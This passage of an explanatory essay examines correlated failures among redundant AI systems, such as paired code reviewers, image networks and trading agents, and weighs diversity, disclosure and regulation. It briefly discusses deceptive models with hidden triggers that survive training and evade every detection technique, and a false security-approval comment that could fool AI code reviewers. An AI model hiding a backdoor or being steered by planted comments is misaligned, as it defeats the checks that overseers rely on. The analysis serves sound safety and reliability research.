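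If the same deceptive models defeated every technique, all the techniques would fail together in 5 percent of cases, however many the developer used. Dung and Mai's table is compatible with either possibility. Researchers could distinguish them by creating many deceptive models and counting how often several techniques fail on the same one. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a hidden trigger from a model. This shows that several techniques can fail on the same model, but not how often that would happen.

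## Keeping components apart

Separation removes the coupling factors that let one cause reach all the components. A company can remove these factors one at a time, but each change prevents only the failures that came through that factor. The table shows what could still make two code reviewers fail together after each change.

| Coupling factor | How to separate the reviewers | What could still make both fail |
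|---|---|---|
| Training data | Use models that learned from different collections | An error that both collections contain |
| Developer | Buy from two companies | Overlapping web text, or distillation from the same teacher |
| Method | Pair a language model with a program that applies fixed rules | A specification that leaves out a requirement |
| Evidence | Give each reviewer its own source | A database that feeds both sources |
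| Supplier | Run the reviewers on different clouds | An operating system that both clouds use |
| Update time | Let one reviewer adopt new versions a month later | A fault that nobody finds within the month |

Moving a component can also create a new shared dependency. In the fault tree with three reviewers, the second and third ran on the same cloud provider. If the company moved the third to the first reviewer's provider, an outage there would stop the first and third reviewers instead.

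Nuclear and aircraft engineers face the same limits. Section 50.62 of the US nuclear regulations requires pressurised-water reactors to have backup equipment that starts an auxiliary water supply and trips the turbine if the normal shutdown system fails. The backup must differ from the shutdown system from the sensor output to the final actuation device. Both can still use the same sensors, so a wrong reading could make both fail. In Boeing's 777, each main flight computer contains three different kinds of processor, which protects against a design fault in one chip. But Boeing decided against separate software versions, so a mistake in the program could affect all three.

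### Training networks to fail on different inputs

Developers can also try to train models to err differently. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tried this with small image-recognition networks in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* They estimated that it would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that a car's vision is safer than a human driver's, but about 52 million if the car had two independent vision systems.

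That saving depends on almost perfect independence. If each system fails with a small probability p and their failures have the correlation r, then

chance that both fail ≈ r × p + p²

If each system fails on one image in 10,000, an independent pair fails together on one in 100 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 raises that to about one in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated that proving the correlation is low enough would take roughly as many images as testing the pair directly.

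In the experiments, changing a network's architecture or how its starting weights were set hardly affected the correlation between two networks' errors. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation, but the networks also became less accurate. The last row of the table follows from the other two, assuming both networks in a pair are equally accurate.

| | Letters, same data | Letters, separate data | Photographs, same data | Photographs, separate data |
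|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Average accuracy | 91.2% | 89.7% | 72.3% | 66.1% |
| Both networks wrong | 6.5% | 6.5% | 22% | 26% |

Separate data therefore did not reduce joint errors on letters and made them more common on photographs. The loss of accuracy is puzzling because, according to the paper, every network trained on the same amount of data. The result may be due more to this setup than to separate data in general.

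The researchers then added a penalty for joint errors. When one network gives a wrong answer, the penalty on the other is −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability it assigns to that same wrong answer. The penalty is 0.1 if p is 10 percent and 2.3 if p is 90 percent. A weight sets how much the penalty counts compared with the ordinary goal of answering correctly.

A moderate weight lowered the correlation on letters from about 0.7 to 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5 percent to almost 94.5 percent. A very large weight brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to 72 percent. Low correlation alone has little value because a network that guesses at random also errs independently of every other network.

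Giving the networks different inputs worked better. Five networks each learned to recognise handwritten digits from a different angle, and their errors had an average correlation of only 0.24 without any penalty. All five were wrong on 3 percent of the digits, whereas independent networks with the same accuracies (70 to 82 percent) would all have been wrong on only about 0.1 percent. Adding the penalty brought no further improvement.

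These were simple networks on simple tasks, so the figures don't apply to language models, though the idea of different views might. For example, the software company could have one reviewer read the code and another examine what the program does when it runs.

A buyer who can't train models can still test several and choose the pair that misses the fewest faults together. But that pair will usually look better than it is. Ten models form 45 pairs. If every pair really misses 5 percent of faults together, a test on 1,000 faults should find about 50 joint misses per pair, but chance typically moves the count by about seven, so the luckiest pair could easily have only 35. The buyer should test the chosen pair again on new faults.

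### Several models from one dataset

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how well a developer can use a single dataset to train several models that are each accurate but rarely all make the same mistake, as if each had learned from its own data. Their results are mathematical and apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

Suppose a single training run has a 10 percent chance of producing a model that wrongly rejects a particular applicant. If the developer splits the data into three independent parts and trains a model on each, the probability that all three reject her is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Each part must be large enough to train an accurate model, so this takes three times as much data.

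Training three models on the same data, with different random choices for things like the starting weights, can correct mistakes caused by those choices. But all three models will probably share any mistake that comes from the particular examples in the dataset.

Cohen and colleagues prove that repeated training does help if the method is stable, meaning that it would usually treat the applicant the same way if the developer kept the random choices and drew a new dataset. Let ρ be the probability that two such datasets lead to different decisions about her, and let q be the chance that one run gets her wrong, which must be below one half. For at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets,

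chance that all k models get her wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and three models, the limit is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, for at least 90 percent of datasets. Stability across datasets helps because the random choices are then the main source of error, and each run makes new ones. But stable methods can need much more data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting unless the developer needs stability for another reason.

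Neither approach can supply information that the data lack. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand belongs to a group whose qualifications look unusual. A dataset of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then reject the group's members. The dataset would need about 6,900 qualified applicants to bring that chance below one in a thousand.

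The calculation for split data also applies to one applicant at a time. When some applicants are harder to assess than others, joint failures will still be more common than independence would predict, as Eckhardt and Lee showed. Two developers' overlapping collections of web text are also not independent samples.

### Different models in one market

Making two components fail together less often doesn't necessarily make the whole system safer, because the components may react to each other. Financial markets are convenient for studying this, and several teams simulated them in 2026.

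In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, then measured how closely the rest matched between models. The match was closer between more capable models, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging such models, however many, would cut the variance of this remaining part by at most about half. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

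That conclusion rests on only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. With 349 models, Kim and colleagues did find that sharing a developer made models agree more on wrong answers. The rest of the trading isn't all error either, because it includes sensible responses to price trends and analysts' opinions.

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, shows that even copies of one model can behave differently. It simulates a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom choose whether to withdraw their money. Withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, so investors who stay receive less if others leave. At one level of the fund's strength, an investor who stays receives 1.20 if nobody leaves and 0.79 if the other 29 do, compared with 1 for leaving.

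When copies of the language model DeepSeek R1 played the investors, some stayed and others left at intermediate levels like this, although they all had the same instructions. The copies had formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Investors run by Q-learning, a simpler method that learns by trial and error, all made the same choice. When the fund could also default, they all withdrew even when the fund was strong, because losses in training had taught them not to stay.

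Shared information can be more dangerous than a shared model. In another simulation by Ross and colleagues, language models traded a single stock alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely when there were more language models. The researchers then gave every model comments that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high, with instructions to trade on a lower figure. In markets with only language models, the average gap between price and true value was then five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral.

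Each of these markets contained only one family of language models, so the simulation doesn't test whether a mixture would have done better. A mixture may not have helped, since all the traders read the same comments.

Giving agents separate information doesn't always make them act differently. When Anand and colleagues gave each copy of DeepSeek R1 its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength, the copies' decisions became more alike. Theory predicts this, because private estimates give investors a basis for guessing what others will do. Separate evidence does help in a vote on whether a database is in use, because the right answer doesn't depend on how the others vote.

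### Varying and staggering automatic actions

Agents with different opinions can still sell at the same time if they follow similar automatic rules. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) separates the effect of similar opinions from the effect of similar rules by simulating AI agents that manage clients' savings. The agents trade 20 American stocks and hold 5 percent of the market. They follow programmed rules, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real language models.

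Kohli assigned one provider 80.5 percent of clients, its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Together, all the agents' opinions were then equivalent to those of only 2.0 independent investors. Spreading clients evenly over an unlimited number of providers would raise that number to just 3.5, because different models' opinions are also correlated.

The table shows how each change affected the size of the market-wide falls that the agents caused. Size here means the fall that only the worst 1 percent of five-day periods exceed.

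| Change | Effect on large falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| More personal advice | 3 to 6% larger |
| Strongest random noise in each agent's opinions | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Daily limit on the agents' trading after a surge | 35% smaller |
| Different settings for each agent's automatic rules | 52% smaller |
| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

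Diverse opinions had little effect because an agent that sells one stock usually buys another, which keeps the money in the market. The large falls came mainly from rules that made agents sell across all their holdings at once. Half of the agents reduced their holdings when prices became more volatile, and some halved them after a client lost 15 percent. Each rule makes sense for one client, but if thousands of agents apply it on the same day, their sales push prices down further.

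The three changes together had no measurable cost for clients. They also reduced large falls by 59 to 70 percent under 14 other sets of assumptions. But the measure is a form of value at risk, so it doesn't show how large the falls beyond the cut-off were. The model also leaves out professional traders, who might anticipate the agents' sales and make the falls smaller or larger.

Using several providers helped when only one of them was wrong. A false, pessimistic view at the provider with 80 percent of clients lowered the market by up to 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent when it affected one of ten equal providers. When the same false view reached every provider, the market fell about 1.2 percent regardless of how many providers there were.

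Kohli therefore agrees with Ross and colleagues that more providers won't prevent every kind of correlated behaviour, but shows a benefit that they couldn't have found in their single-model markets. The papers differ more clearly on adding random noise to what agents see or believe. Ross and colleagues mention it as a possible way to make models less alike, but in Kohli's simulation it greatly increased trading and cost clients money, and the strongest noise made large falls worse.

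The fund experiment challenges Kohli's assumption that agents on the same provider share most of their opinion, because copies of DeepSeek R1 disagreed about what to do. How much copies agree probably depends on the decision. They may read a company's accounts similarly but make different guesses about whether other investors will panic. For agents that copy each other, Nagaraj and Lee recommend another kind of separation, making the settings in which they interact independent.

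### What separation costs

A more varied set of systems is often less accurate, because the company has to use some that are not the best available. It also costs more to run, because each supplier needs its own contract, security checks and tests after every update, and the company may lose bulk discounts.

Using more suppliers can also give attackers more ways in. Suppose each reviewer's supplier has a 2 percent chance per year of a break-in that exposes its customers' code. With three suppliers, the yearly chance that at least one exposes the company's code is 5.9 percent. An extra reviewer can catch a fault that the others miss, but it can't protect code that another supplier has leaked.

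Even if diversity is worth these drawbacks for society as a whole, individual companies may not choose it. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can make society worse off, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives, because it makes everyone's errors coincide. A company that considers only its own results may still do better by choosing the shared algorithm.

Suppose a thousand companies choose between two models. Each model has a 1 percent chance per year of a failure that costs every company using it $1 million. The better model saves its users $15,000 a year. If more than two thirds of the companies fail together, a payment system stops and every company loses another $2 million, whichever model it uses.

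If all the companies use the better model, each expects to lose $30,000 a year. If they split evenly between the two models, the payment system almost never stops, and the average cost falls to $17,500, including the $15,000 in savings that half of them give up. But a company that switched to the weaker model alone would expect to lose $45,000, because it would give up the $15,000 and still suffer when the payment system stopped. And under an even split, any company on the weaker model could save $15,000 by switching to the better one.

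Investment managers may have a further reason to follow the crowd, because being wrong alone can damage a career more than being wrong with everyone else. Meng and Chen (2026) model this pressure in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* and find that a gradual increase in it can cause a sudden shift to near-universal use of similar AI. In the model, people lose skill while they rely on the AI, so the pressure has to fall below the level that caused the shift before it reverses. Meng and Chen estimate that the resulting feedback makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger. That range uses US investors' quarterly holdings reports, and they acknowledge that one of its main inputs, the strength of the feedback from predictions to prices, has no direct causal estimate.

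### Disclosure and limits on correlation

Ross and colleagues suggest that regulators might require developers to disclose where their models come from. Existing summaries of training data don't measure overlap, so disclosing which products use the same base model might be more useful. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, models from one pretraining run had nearly identical weak points.

Disclosure gives a careful buyer better information, but it doesn't change the incentive to use the same model as everyone else. Ross and colleagues also propose audits that measure how alike the models in use are. Regulators could also limit the correlation between the models' errors, but a developer could meet such a limit by making its model worse. Two reviewers that each miss 10 percent of faults, with a correlation of 0.39, both miss the same 4.5 percent of faults. If each missed 25 percent with a correlation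 of 0.1, the pair would meet the limit more easily but would both miss the same 8 percent or so. A limit on joint failures would avoid this problem, but it would still depend on which failures the auditors test for.

For markets, Kohli proposes monitoring what agents do instead of which models they use. His index combines the volatility of the agents' total trading, the volatility of prices, and an estimate of how strongly trades move prices. Across 240 simulated economies, the index measured in the first half of a run explained 56 percent of the variation in the size of large falls in the second half. The concentration of providers explained none of it. But both the index and the simulations rely on Kohli's assumptions about how trades affect prices, so the index still needs a test on real trading.

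Regulators could calculate such an index without seeing any client's trades if each company sent encrypted totals that can be read only after they are added together. The combined total could also trigger a temporary limit on the agents' trading. The strictest limit Kohli tried, when used alone, was active on 54 percent of days, which would disrupt ordinary business. When agents also had varied rules and slower trades, a looser limit was active on only 0.7 percent of days.

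Varying the rules' settings worked best against sales triggered by volatility, while slower trading worked better against sales triggered by a client's losses. A regulator would therefore need to know which rules are common before deciding what to require. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Central Bank's summary of the fund experiment, also suggests circuit breakers, which halt trading during a crisis and limit the damage from selling that has already begun, whatever caused it.

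### A third model or a different kind of check

Suppose the software company tests its two AI reviewers on 1,000 known faults and finds that 50 get past both. It can afford one more check, either a third AI model from another developer or a program that looks for insecure code with fixed rules. The company makes 10,000 changes a year, 200 of them flawed. It tests both options on the same faults and on a sample of good changes, with these invented results:

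| | Third AI model | Fixed-rule program |
|---|---|---|
| Misses out of all 1,000 faults | 100 | 400 |
| Catches out of the 50 that pass both reviewers | 12 | 30 |
| Flawed changes that still ship each year | 7.6 | 4 |
| Good changes wrongly blocked each year | 98 | 294 |

Like the list of text patterns in Yang's tests, the fixed-rule program is less accurate overall than the third model but is the better addition. Of the 50 faults, the program catches 24 that the model misses, and the model catches six that the program misses. If the two were equally good at catching these faults, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 700 tests.

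The program's disadvantage is its false alarms. If each takes an engineer 20 minutes to clear, the program takes up about 65 more hours of engineers' time a year than the model. It also stops 3.6 more flawed changes, so it is worth the extra time if a shipped flaw creates more than about 18 hours of work for the company.

The program also removes coupling factors that the test may not reveal. A false comment about security approval might fool all three AI models, but the program ignores comments. A faulty model update wouldn't affect it either. However, it can't catch faults that no rule covers, and an attacker who learned the rules could avoid them.

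The company could later add the third model, which would catch six of the 20 faults that get past the other three checks. This would stop about one more flawed change a year but add 33 hours of false alarms. Before paying for a fifth check, the company should find out what the remaining 14 faults have in common. If most of them break an unwritten requirement, correcting the specification would help more than adding another reviewer.
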